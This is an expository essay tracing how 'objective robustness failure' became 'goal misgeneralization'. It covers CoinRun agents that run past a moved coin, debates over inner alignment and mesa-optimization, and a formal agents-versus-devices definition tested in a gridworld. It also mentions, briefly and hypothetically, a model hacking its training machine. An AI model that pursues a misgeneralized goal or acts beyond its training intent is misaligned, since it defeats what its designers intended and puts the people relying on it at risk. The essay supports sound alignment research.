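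Suppose CoinRun's designers want the agent to get the coin but reward it for reaching the right-hand end of the level. The coin is always at that end in the training levels, so the agent gets it anyway, which makes the reward outer aligned in Shah's sense. A perfect maximizer of that reward would run past a coin in the middle of a level, so the reward is not outer aligned in Hubinger's sense. The reward the team actually used, for touching the coin, is outer aligned in both senses, yet it would train practically the same agent.

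The main argument for Shah's definition is that the trained model isn't affected by how an objective would score behavior outside training. Designers can also check how a model behaved in training, but it is much harder to work out how an objective would score every possible situation.

The drawback is that more of the problem moves into the second step. An objective-focused researcher would tell the careless designers to fix their reward. On Shah's division the reward is fine, and the moved coin is a generalization problem whichever reward they used. One forum reader asked whether it would be an outer alignment failure if a model hacked the computer it was training on and started doing catastrophic things over the internet. The case is awkward for this division because the behavior happens during training, which suggests an outer alignment failure, but the objective may never have encouraged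 it.

Hubinger and Shah also define "robustness" differently. Hubinger calls an agent robust if it still performs well on its training objective in new situations, while Shah requires only that it behave acceptably in them. A CoinRun agent that stood still on any unfamiliar level would fail Hubinger's standard but might pass Shah's, since it would do no harm.

### How capability failures disappear

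On either approach, researchers want to distinguish a skilled agent with the wrong goal from an unskilled one. Hubinger's definitions were supposed to do this by measuring an agent's skill against its behavioral objective, which is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The team noticed that this measure can make capability failures impossible.

Suppose the inference method assumes that the agent's behavior is optimal. It must then return an objective by which everything the agent does, in every situation, is the best thing it could have done. Such an objective always exists. For an agent with policy π, one example is

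$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent gets the maximum reward at every step for whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues had pointed this out themselves, writing that any system arguably has a behavioral objective, "including bricks and bottle caps", and that the bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap. They concluded that such objectives are uninteresting when the system isn't an optimizer.

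This definition had a more serious consequence for the camp team, because under it no behavior, however clumsy, can count as a loss of capability. A CoinRun agent that walks into a buzzsaw on an unfamiliar level counts as succeeding at walking into buzzsaws.

Measuring skill against the training objective doesn't help. The clumsy agent doesn't get the coin, so an observer who treats its behavior as optimal will infer that it has a different objective. Every capability failure is then also an objective failure. Either way, *2-D Robustness* is left with only one of its two axes. The team added that anyone who knew this kind of behavioral objective would already know what the model does in every situation, and could judge its safety without talking about alignment.

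The alternative is an inference method that allows for mistakes. This is closer to what Hubinger meant, since he wrote that the "optimal policy" in his definitions was what an agent would do if it never made mistakes. Under such a method, the agent at the buzzsaw may want to reach the end of the level but be bad at avoiding buzzsaws. But the method requires deciding which actions are mistakes and which express a strange preference, and the team thought it very unclear how to do that.

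A later reviewer of Hubinger's definitions showed that the difficulty also arises with people, using the example of a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. By Hubinger's definitions, someone with a good objective who does something terrible must lack capability robustness. The reviewer could not see in what sense this researcher lacked it.

The difficulty also has a mathematical basis. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn about a person's goals from complete knowledge of their behavior. They described the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

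Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They admit the proof is trivial, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward is. So behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails too, because several useless explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

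- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π given above
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of R_π

Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. In CoinRun, the sensible explanation is that the agent wants to reach the end of the level and is good at getting there. The reversed explanation is that the agent wants to avoid the end of the level but plans so badly that it keeps getting there.

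Some of these results are only semi-formal, because the complexity of an explanation depends on the computer language it's written in. But the ambiguity is worse than the usual kind in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching an agent in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which the observer can't get from observation.

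People make such assumptions without noticing, which is why hardly anyone would accept the mirror-image account of CoinRun. The camp team also had information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, since it had trained the agent and knew what the training was for. So the theorem doesn't make the team's interpretation unreasonable, but it does mean that the interpretation depended on something besides the recorded behavior. In 2021 the team had no formal account of what that was.

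### Why a finite record doesn't help

The team also rejected a more modest definition, under which the behavioral objective is whatever the agent appears to pursue in the situations researchers have observed so far. This definition doesn't assume perfect inference from unlimited data, which is an extreme idealization, but many objectives fit any finite record of behavior, and they imply different future behavior. On the CoinRun training levels, for example, the agent appears to seek the coin. That objective fits every successful playthrough but gives the wrong prediction as soon as the coin moves.

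A month later, a forum commenter explained how this complicates any measurement of skill. Suppose an agent's behavior so far fits three objectives, X, Y and Z. A researcher tests its capability robustness by measuring how well it does at X in a new environment. If it does badly, it may have lost its skills, or its objective may never have been X. The CoinRun tests have the same problem, with getting the coin as X. The team could argue against lost skills only because the agent was visibly doing well at something else.

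The commenter suggested imagining an experimenter who can put the agent into every possible environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had proved that such an experimenter could recover the agent's reward function, apart from trivial differences such as rescaling. But the proof assumes, as the commenter noted, that the agent always acts optimally, which is the same assumption that had ruled out capability failures.

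The commenter later withdrew part of the proposal, having assumed that an optimizer must always act consistently with its objective. But a person may want above all to be happy and still often do things that don't make them happy.

### The intentional stance

The team fell back on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will act to get what it wants.

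In the 2021 preprint, Langosco, Sharkey and their co-authors said that a system has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective is useful for predicting what it does. An agent that acts at random fails this test, since no goal helps to predict its next move. The test also excludes R_π, because nobody can write that function down without already knowing the policy, so it doesn't help to predict anything new. The agent doesn't need to represent the goal internally, so the team could apply the test without knowing whether its networks were mesa-optimizers.

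Under this test, an agent can again have capability failures. The description "It is trying to reach the end of the level" predicts most of what the CoinRun agent does across many levels. If the agent gets stuck on a few, the description is still useful, and the observer can treat those cases as mistakes instead of assuming the agent wanted to get stuck.

The team gave up some precision for this. Usefulness comes in degrees, and two observers may disagree about whether a description is useful enough. In the keys and chests environment, the team said it was applying the intentional stance when it described the agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". The added words cover behavior that the key-collecting goal wouldn't predict, and the test doesn't limit how many such additions a goal can take before it stops being a goal. The conference paper later offered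 a formal test.

The team also worried that the stance might work poorly for powerful AI systems. People naturally think about intelligent behavior in terms of goals, but a powerful system might run on a complicated mixture of rules of thumb that happened to work in training. Asking about its objective would then not help much in predicting what it does in a new situation. The maze network that interpretability researchers studied in 2023 is a small example, since it learned both to head for the corner and to go for nearby cheese.

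The team thought the objective-focused approach was still worth keeping if models turn out to plan around goals they represent internally and researchers can learn to find those goals inside the network.

### The team's choice of name

By this point the team had undermined its own distinction by accepting that, judging by behavior alone, robustness failures lie on a spectrum from lost capabilities to wrong objectives. The team found it more natural to say that the CoinRun agent had learned to avoid obstacles and navigate levels, and that its objective was something like getting to the end. But one could also say that the agent had failed to learn the general capability of pursuing coins.

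A forum reader asked for an example of a capability failure that one couldn't redescribe as an objective failure, as another reader had in 2019. The team defended the distinction on practical grounds because, like Mikulik in 2019, it thought a capable model with the wrong objective was more dangerous than an incapable one.

It gave two reasons for the name "objective robustness". First, the name fit the most straightforward reading of the results, in which the agents had skills general enough to use coherently out-of-distribution but no longer used them for the training objective. Second, many people strongly associated "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimization and might have mistaken the work for the first empirical demonstration of it. The experiments could not have shown mesa-optimization, because recordings of an agent running past coins don't reveal whether its network performs a search.

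The worry about mesa-optimization is the better reason. The results fit "inner misalignment" equally well in the broad sense, and the team conceded in a footnote that it could have used that term under the generalization-focused approach. It chose "objective robustness" mainly because of what readers would wrongly infer from "inner misalignment".

The team wrote that they did "not feel completely satisfied with this terminology". They wanted the forum to agree on shared terms, partly because clearer language would help when talking to machine-learning researchers, who already knew about ordinary robustness failures. In the preprint's list of limitations, Langosco, Sharkey and their co-authors acknowledged that a better categorization might one day replace the split between objective and capability robustness.

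The careful wording only partly kept the two terms separate. In the post about the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco wrote of "objective robustness/inner alignment" as though the two were one problem, and the post carries the forum's "Inner Alignment" tag. In the highest-rated comment, the researcher Neel Nanda praised the work and hoped for more experiments on inner alignment. In a newsletter summary, Shah listed objective robustness, inner alignment and mesa-optimization together as an idea that readers had met before.

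### The debate over the terms

Reversing the team's choice, one commenter on the terminology post proposed that "inner alignment" cover all objective robustness failures and that people who meant mesa-optimization say so. This would leave open whether failures without mesa-optimization could be catastrophic, and people wouldn't have to decide whether humans are mesa-optimizers.

Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach. He told his newsletter's readers not to treat this as independent evidence, because the post's account of the approach drew on his presentations, his comments and his conversations with the authors. He objected to the other approach because he didn't expect real systems to have mesa-objectives in the usual sense, such as a simple function that the system maximizes.

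On 22 July 2021 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined Hubinger's definitions in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* and noticed a problem close to the one the camp team had found. Hubinger had defined intent alignment through the behavioral objective, which depends on what a system accomplishes. "Intent" then describes the system's effects, so it is unclear why anyone would distinguish intent alignment from not doing harm.

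Demski proposed defining intent alignment through the mesa-objective instead. A system's intent would be aligned if its mesa-objective matched the training objective and the training objective matched what people want. Demski also proposed replacing capability robustness with "inner robustness", which means pursuing the mesa-objective well in new situations. Demski wanted definitions that were easier to teach, and dreaded explaining to beginners that inner alignment isn't the direct counterpart of outer alignment in Hubinger's scheme.

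In this scheme, the objective-focused approach no longer includes objective robustness. Demski thought this was "a bit of a shame" and moved objective robustness to the generalization-focused approach, where it seemed to fit better. The scheme would not have helped much in describing the camp team's results, because nobody knew whether the CoinRun network had a mesa-objective.

Jack Koch, one of the camp team, agreed that intent should not be defined purely by behavior but objected to limiting it to mesa-optimizers. Koch didn't expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice and believed Shah didn't either. A reader, surprised by this, cited a two-year-old comment in which Shah had argued that deep learning would have to produce optimizing systems to reach human-level performance. Koch added that human goals are too messy to fit the definition of a mesa-objective, so under Demski's proposal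 humans could not act intentionally. Demski replied that behavioral objectives rest on a similar assumption. Both concepts summarize a policy by a function it optimizes, and they differ in whether the system itself represents that function.

Demski also asked Shah how he could define "acceptable" behavior without a notion of intent. Shah answered that he didn't hope to, and would be happy for "acceptable" to mean "trying to do what we want". So the generalization-focused approach still depends on what an agent is trying to do, even though its two steps don't mention objectives. Shah's disagreement with Hubinger was narrower than it first appears, and was about whether what an agent is trying to do would take the form of a single function inside the network.

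Four days after the first post, Demski combined the two approaches in one diagram. At first, both appeared to need outer alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness. Objective-focused researchers group the first two because both concern having the right goal, while generalization-focused researchers group the two kinds of robustness because both concern unfamiliar situations. Demski revised the diagram because the camp team had shown that the approaches also define some of the terms differently.

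Under the revision, objective robustness requires an agent to keep pursuing its training objective in new situations, but training only shows it how that objective scores familiar ones. Demski thought researchers could supply the missing information either with better training data and suitable inductive biases, or by developing inner alignment techniques that give the model the right objective directly.

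Shah preferred to work on generalization, and suggested that developers could retrain a system often enough that its circumstances never change much between retrainings, or train several models and act only when all of them agree. CoinRun suggests a weakness in the second idea. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level all tended to run right, so a group of them would probably agree even while running past the coin.

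After this exchange Demski changed the definition of objective robustness to match Shah's view more closely. Within nine months of Hubinger's post the term had acquired several meanings:

| Who and when | What objective robustness requires |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, November 2020 | Doing as well as possible on the behavioral objective would also be good by the standard of the training objective |
| The camp team, June 2021 | The goal that is useful for predicting the agent out-of-distribution is still the training objective |
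| Demski, July 2021 | The behavioral objective stays aligned with the training objective in new situations |
| Demski, after talking to Shah | The behavioral objective generalizes acceptably |

The CoinRun agent fails the first three of these requirements. Whether it fails the last depends on how bad it is to miss a coin.

At the end of the post with the diagram, Demski admitted to thinking of objective robustness as the real inner alignment problem. In the comments, Koch also wished that people would agree to redefine "inner alignment" that way. Koch had kept the narrow meaning partly for consistency with Hubinger, but mostly to avoid confusing readers who associated the term with mesa-optimization.

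People found it easier to agree on the experiments than on the vocabulary. In a later forum discussion, one user adopted the broad meaning of "inner alignment failure", conceding that it was far from a mathematical definition but noting that people seemed to agree on the examples. Another user, who had complained about the confusion over the term, then looked at the camp team's work and liked that the team had compared objective and capability robustness without having to settle what "inner alignment" meant.

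## How "objective robustness failure" became "goal misgeneralization"

The name that the camp team defended in June 2021 lasted about a year. In the ICML paper, Langosco and colleagues call the same behavior "goal misgeneralization". They note in one sentence of the related-work section that an earlier public version used "objective robustness failure", but they don't explain the change. They gave a reason, and credited someone for the new name, only in version 4 of the preprint.

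| Text | The failure | The failure it contrasts with | Wider category |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv version 2, June 2021 | objective robustness failure | capability robustness failure | robustness failure |
| ICML proceedings, July 2022 | goal misgeneralization | capability generalization failure | robustness failure |
| arXiv version 4, June 2022 | goal misgeneralization | capability generalization failure | generalization failure |
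| arXiv version 7, January 2023 | goal misgeneralization | capability generalization failure | generalization failure |

The rows follow the order in which the texts seem to have been written. The proceedings came out three weeks after version 4, but version 4 looks like the later draft. It corrects small errors that are still in the proceedings and adds a footnote explaining why Laurent Orseau is an author of the preprint but not of the official ICML submission.

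The authors first renamed the two failures for the conference, but they still called goal misgeneralization a kind of out-of-distribution robustness failure, the category they had used for objective robustness failure in 2021. They then changed that category in version 4.

### Old words in the conference paper

The plot of the CoinRun sweep, which varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin, uses both the old and new terms. Its legend includes "Goal Misgeneralization" and a baseline agent that is "fully objective nonrobust". A reader who didn't know the 2021 version would have to guess that the second phrase describes an agent that shows goal misgeneralization as badly as possible.

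Elsewhere in the proceedings, Langosco and colleagues write that a badly specified reward can produce failures similar to "objective non-robustness". They also say that nearly every real problem needs varied training "to achieve capability robustness". They then discuss the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, and ask whether the actor is "robustly optimizing a non-robust critic" or the other way round. They call the critic's mistake a "robustness failure".

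In version 4 they rewrote most of these passages. The comparison with a badly specified reward now refers to goal misgeneralization, and the critic "misgeneralizes". They removed the questions about robust and non-robust components and changed the related-work heading from "Out-of-Distribution Robustness" to "Out-of-Distribution Generalization". But they kept their description of the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", which would be hard to express as concisely in the new vocabulary.

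In some sentences in the proceedings, the old term seems to have been replaced without anyone rereading the surrounding text. One concerns methods that train a model to rely on features whose connection to the right answer holds across several environments. According to the paper, such methods might help a model learn the true cause of its reward and "increase goal misgeneralization". The authors must mean that the methods would reduce it. The sentence makes sense if it originally ended with "objective robustness", which one would want to increase.

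Another passage distinguishes goal misgeneralization from the problem of specifying a reward, on the grounds that "it may still fail even if the reward function is perfectly specified". This makes sense for objective robustness, which can fail, but not for goal misgeneralization, which is itself the failure. A third sentence begins with a lowercase letter, "goal misgeneralization tends to arise", as it might after an automatic replacement. Version 4 capitalized the word but left the other two sentences unchanged.

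A smaller leftover is the intentional stance, an idea from Daniel Dennett that much of the 2021 argument relied on. The proceedings version still uses the phrase "applying the intentional stance" when it describes the agent in keys and chests as a collector of keys. It no longer explains the phrase or cites Dennett, so the phrase would mean little to a reader who hadn't met it before. Version 4 drops the phrase and just describes the agent.

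They also became more consistent about what to call the goal the designers wanted. In the proceedings, they usually call it the "intended objective", but they call it "the true reward" when discussing inverse reinforcement learning and describe the coin as "the reward" when discussing the critic. They changed both to "intended objective" in version 4. They also replaced "possible objectives" with "possible reward functions" in the main text on the gridworld, a small grid of squares on which they tested their formal definition.

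The renaming was less thorough in the appendices. In version 4, the unfinished appendix on unidentifiability still gives "objective non-robustness" as a cause, and the appendix on the gridworld test has labels such as "OR Failure" and "CR Failure", where OR and CR stand for objective robustness and capability robustness.

### When the name changed

Two of the old terms appear in material that the 2021 paper didn't contain. The authors added the "fully objective nonrobust" baseline for the conference version. The gridworld test was also new, and Orseau ran it to a specification by Lauro Langosco and David Krueger, who had joined the project after the first preprint.

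So at least some of the authors were still using the 2021 vocabulary while they prepared new work for ICML. The formal definition came when Krueger joined, but the terminology doesn't seem to have changed immediately.

This evidence fits two histories. The authors may have changed the name late, after most of the paper existed, and replaced the old terms in a hurry. Or they may have settled on the new name earlier but kept using the old abbreviations in plotting scripts and working notes, and a few ended up in the published paper. The gridworld labels slightly favor the second history, because Orseau joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, when the paper was presumably well advanced.

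The abstract on the paper's official web page already uses "goal misgeneralization" but doesn't mention a formal definition, while the abstract printed in the paper presents the definition as one of the main contributions. Conferences often collect the web abstract separately and earlier. If that happened here, Langosco and colleagues had the name before they decided to give the definition such prominence. The web abstract could also simply be a shorter edit of the printed one, so I would not put much weight on this difference.

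### Where the name came from

In the proceedings version, the footnote to the new term discusses only the word "goal". Langosco and colleagues name no source for the term as a whole, either in that version or in the slides for their ICML talk. Someone who read only the official paper would reasonably assume that its authors had invented the term.

In version 4 they say they adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues (2022) "in order to avoid confusion with reward misspecification". In the proceedings acknowledgements they thank Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger for guidance and feedback, and in version 4 they also thank Shah for proposing the term.

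The citation looks odd because Langosco and his co-authors credited a paper that the public could not read for another three months. Version 4 went up on 25 June 2022, but the DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues didn't reach arXiv until 4 October. DeepMind announced it three days later in a post by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*.

The acknowledgement, which credits Shah with proposing the term, largely explains this. Shah had advised the team since the camp project, so he could suggest the name directly while he and his DeepMind colleagues were working on their own paper. The camp team and Krueger published the term before he did, but the ICML paper doesn't say when he suggested it or whether they had seen a draft of the DeepMind paper.

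This credit is only for the name. In both the proceedings and version 4, Langosco and colleagues say that Hubinger and colleagues, and Vladimir Mikulik, were perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between the two kinds of failure, in 2019. They also mention an older term, "reward-result gap", for a mismatch between the objective used to train a model and the objective its behavior suggests. Krueger co-wrote the 2018 paper that used this term, so he had already helped publish one name for a closely related problem.

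"Reward-result gap" would have been an awkward replacement because it doesn't indicate whether the model has kept its skills. A CoinRun agent that gets stuck in front of a wall and one that runs past the coin both fall short of what their designers rewarded, but the authors wanted a name for only the second case.

### A failure instead of a property

"Objective robustness" is a property an agent can have, so the team had to call what went wrong in CoinRun an "objective robustness failure" or "non-robustness". "Goal misgeneralization" refers to the failure itself.

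Langosco and colleagues write in the proceedings that Hubinger used "objective robustness" to refer to the failure, but Hubinger had used it for the property that is missing when the failure occurs. They added the word "failure" in version 4. The sentence about methods that would "increase goal misgeneralization" probably has the same origin, because replacing the name of a desirable property with the name of a failure reverses the sentence's meaning.

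A name for the failure is convenient for experimenters, who can count how often an agent misgeneralizes, as the team did in its CoinRun sweep, and plot the result under that label. The name is less convenient for describing success, so the paper uses "correct goal generalization" when explaining how the maze agent improved with more varied training.

The new term also fits less well into Hubinger's 2020 scheme, in which objective robustness was one of several linked desirable properties. One now has to say that the agent gets a good behavioral objective if its training objective is good and its goal does *not* misgeneralize. The logic is the same, but the old vocabulary was better for asking what would be enough for safety, and the new one is better for reporting what agents do.

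The new pair of names is also lopsided. The authors contrast "goal misgeneralization" with "capability generalization failure" rather than "capability misgeneralization". They don't comment on this, but the wording suits the cases they have in mind. An agent that gets stuck has failed to carry its skills over to the new level, whereas the agent that runs past the coin has carried over the wrong goal.

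### "Goal" instead of "objective"

The authors give only one reason for adopting Shah's term, which is to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. They don't say which part of the old name caused the confusion, but the most likely source is the word "objective". In machine learning, the objective is usually the function that training maximizes or minimizes, so a reader could easily take "objective robustness failure" to mean that this function was badly chosen and broke down in new situations.

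The problem in CoastRunners was a faulty reward, and the paper distinguishes this from its own problem in a footnote. CoinRun's reward for touching the coin was fine, so a name that implied the reward was at fault would mislead people about what needs fixing.

Shah and colleagues draw the same contrast at the start of their announcement. They first describe specification gaming, in which a system exploits a poor choice of what it is rewarded for, then introduce goal misgeneralization as a subtler way of ending up with undesired goals. Shah may therefore have had this distinction in mind when he proposed the name, although neither text gives his reasons.

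The old title may also have been easy to misread. "Objective" can be an adjective, so someone glancing at *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* could think the paper was about measuring robustness without bias. None of the authors mentions this.

They kept the word "objective" in the definition, where the reward the designers chose is the "intended objective" and the one the agent appears to pursue is its "behavioral objective". The adjectives prevent most misunderstandings there, but the paper is left using "goal" in the name of the failure and "objective" for the goals themselves.

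"Goal" is ambiguous too, which is why Langosco and colleagues added a footnote in the proceedings. In reinforcement learning, a goal state is a particular situation the agent has to reach, such as standing on the square with the cheese. They explain that they mean "goal-directed (optimizing) behavior more broadly". The caption to their opening figure uses both senses. "Goal position fixed" refers to where the coin is, while the agent's "goal of collecting coins" refers to what it is trying to do. "Goal misgeneralization" uses the second sense.

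The word "optimizing" in that footnote is also a little surprising, given how carefully the team had avoided claims about mesa-optimization in 2021. In version 4, they added a note saying that on a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization might amount to the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimization. They wrote that they preferred a different term to emphasize the connection with out-of-distribution generalization and to avoid depending on "a notion of optimization", citing a 2021 text by Shah.

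The two notes are compatible if "optimizing" describes only how the agent's behavior looks from outside. The definition in the proceedings supports this reading, since it requires an agent that "appears to optimize" a different reward. Still, someone who read only the first note might well conclude that the term implies some kind of optimizer.

### "Generalization" instead of "robustness"

The note on mesa-optimization comes closest to explaining why the authors wanted the word "generalization". But "objective robustness" didn't depend on a notion of optimization either, so the note doesn't explain why they dropped "robustness". The rest of the explanation has to be inferred.

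"Robustness" suggests that a system either holds up under new conditions or breaks down. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit this description well, because its habit of running to the end of the level holds up very well when the coin moves. The result is a robustness failure only if "robustness" refers to the *intended* objective. "Generalization" directs attention to what the agent learned from its training levels and carried over to new ones, which is what the experiments were about.

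It also makes the link to other kinds of machine learning easier to see. An image classifier may learn to recognize an animal by its usual background and then fail on a photograph taken somewhere else. In the introduction to the proceedings, Langosco and colleagues use the term "competent misgeneralization" for both this sort of reliance on unreliable features and their own agents' behavior.

The choice also fits Shah's side of the 2021 debate, which focused on generalization. His term treats the problem as one of generalization but still refers to goals, so people on either side can use it. That may have helped the term more than any of the reasons the authors gave.

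The old and new categories were both in use at the conference. ICML's listing for the paper has the abstract with "robustness failure" and eight subject keywords, which include robustness but not generalization. In the slides, the authors don't use the word "robustness". They present "two ways to fail out-of-distribution", a capability generalization failure and goal misgeneralization, and illustrate the first with an agent whose view of CoinRun they had corrupted by changing the contrast.

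## The formal definition and the tests added for the conference paper

The 2021 preprint left "behavioral objective" informal, although Langosco, Sharkey and their co-authors saw that a more rigorous definition could let researchers state a property of an agent's goal and then look for it inside the network. The conference paper provides a definition and two new tests of what the CoinRun agent was heading for. The definition and the tests fit together a little awkwardly, because stronger evidence that the agent simply moves right makes it less clear that the agent has a goal under the definition.

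### Agents and devices

The definition borrows its method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned Daniel Dennett's idea into a calculation. In that paper, a system that receives observations and responds with actions can be described as a device, by giving the rule that links the two, or as an agent, by naming the goal it acts to achieve.

The better description is the one that makes the behavior easier to predict. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule ("if it's too cold, start heating") and the goal ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally simple. The goal is the better description for the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the network's rule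 is a huge list of numbers.

Like AlphaGo's network, the CoinRun network is, strictly speaking, a fixed rule. It maps images to actions, picking each action from a single frame. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether a goal describes it more simply than the rule does.

Langosco and colleagues express this with two probabilities. Let τ (tau) be a trajectory, meaning the record of what the agent encountered and did in one playthrough. The agent mixture is

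$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$$

Here R is a possible reward function, and η_agt(R) is its prior, the weight an observer gives it before seeing any behavior. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce this trajectory. The observer multiplies the two for every R under consideration and adds up the results. The device mixture has the same form:

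$$p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

Each d is a fixed policy, η_dev(d) is its prior, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability of getting τ by running d in the environment. In their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues described the two mixtures more simply, as the probability of the trajectory if the policy is goal-directed and the probability if it is not.

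Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the out-of-distribution test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

The definition sets no threshold for "low", which is reasonable because the threshold will depend on the task. The paper also doesn't specify which average it means by "on average", which is more of a problem. Long trajectories have extremely small probabilities, so a few short ones would dominate an average of the raw probabilities. Averaging the logarithms would avoid this.

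Anyone using the definition also has to choose p_agt(τ | R). Langosco and colleagues mention one popular option, the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Under this model, the size of the reward matters. In CoinRun, the coin's 10 points would make a trajectory that gets it about 22,000 times as likely as an otherwise similar one that doesn't. If the coin were worth 1 point, the factor would be 2.7, although the goal would be the same. Another option is to train a new system on R and see how it behaves, but Langosco and colleagues note that this is usually intractable.

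### Scoring a path on a grid

The team tested the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, where the only actions are to move up, down, left or right. Each fixed goal is to reach one particular square, and a movable goal is to reach the intended square wherever it is. All the goals have equal prior weight.

For p_agt(τ | R), the team used neither of the options above. Following Orseau and colleagues, they assumed an agent that makes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1:

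$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R) = \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon$$

Each mistake counts against the proposed goal but does not rule it out. Suppose a path has ten steps and exactly one of the four moves is best at each step. If the system makes the best move every time, the integral is 1/11. If it makes one mistake, the integral is 1/330. A system choosing at random would produce any given ten-step path with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

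Because the observer doesn't know the goal in advance, it has to divide its probability among about 400 possible goals. The perfect path therefore gets a probability of roughly 1/11 × 1/400, or 1 in 4,400.

A gridworld device has much less information about its surroundings than an agent does. Its action depends only on the direction it last moved and the kind of square next to it in that direction. The original version by Orseau and colleagues had six kinds of square and four directions, which gives 24 situations and around 10¹⁴ possible rules. Langosco and colleagues used four kinds of square (empty, wall, start and goal), gave every rule equal weight, and allowed devices to make mistakes too.

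Now suppose the ten-step path runs straight down a corridor. A device needs only one table entry to produce this path, "if the way ahead is clear, keep going". A quarter of all devices have that entry, so the path's probability under the device mixture is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1 in 44. This is a hundred times its probability under the agent mixture, so a straight walk counts as the behavior of a device, even if it ends at the goal.

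A device that has been moving right over empty squares has no signal to turn upward, because the square in front of it looks the same as the last one, but someone who knows the goal can predict the turn. The more turns a path has that only make sense given a destination, the more the calculation favors an agent over a device.

### The gridworld results

The team fixed a start square and a goal square, as though a policy had learned to get from one to the other, and then generated four types of trajectory:

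- In-distribution: the shortest path from a random start to the usual goal.
- Goal misgeneralization: the shortest path from a random start to the usual goal square, although the goal is now somewhere else.
- Capability failure: random moves for 50 steps from a random start. If the path happens to cross the memorized route, it follows that route to the goal.
- Robust: the shortest path from a random start to the goal, wherever it is.

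The paper reports each mixture's negative log probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation. With even prior odds between agent and device, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\mathrm{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a-b}}$$

where a is the negative log probability under the agent mixture and b is the one under the device mixture.

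| Trajectory | Agent (a) | Device (b) | Posterior worked out from a and b | Posterior in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.047 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.999999998 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, a − b is −15.9, so the trajectory is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The paper's 0.9999 is evidently the resulting probability truncated to four decimal places, since rounding would have given 1.0000.

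The gap for capability failure is larger. A difference of exactly 3 gives a posterior of 0.047, but the reported 0.0674 requires a difference of about 2.63. Rounding is enough to explain this, because if 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and the posterior between 0.12 and 0.02. If each row averages many trajectories, computing a posterior for each one and then averaging could also shift the result.

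The priors in the paper's appendix don't explain the figure of 0.0674. They weigh goals against other goals and devices against other devices, so 72 and 69 already include them. Only the prior odds between agents and devices could still affect the result. A difference of exactly 3 would give 0.0674 only if the prior for agents were about 59%, but Orseau and colleagues, whose method the team followed, used 50%.

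The capability failure row also shows that a random walker can count as a device, by a narrow margin, even though neither description fits it. Guessing each of the 50 moves at random from four options would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture scores 69, so it explains almost nothing about this trajectory, and the agent mixture does slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had found the same pattern with 100 random moves, where the device scored 141.64, the agent 144.11, and random guessing would have scored 138.6.

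The two mixtures can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from robust behavior, because both look like an agent's behavior, so the definition has to rely on its first condition, low reward, to distinguish them. The in-distribution and goal misgeneralization paths are both shortest paths to the same square and differ only in where the designers wanted the system to go. The scores of 5.7 and 14.1 probably differ because some paths are longer or more winding than others.

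The gridworld test is fairly modest. Langosco and colleagues show that the formula gives the expected answers for behavior they constructed to fit each label. No network learned these policies, and random wandering is an easy capability failure to recognize.

### Competent, unlucky or slow

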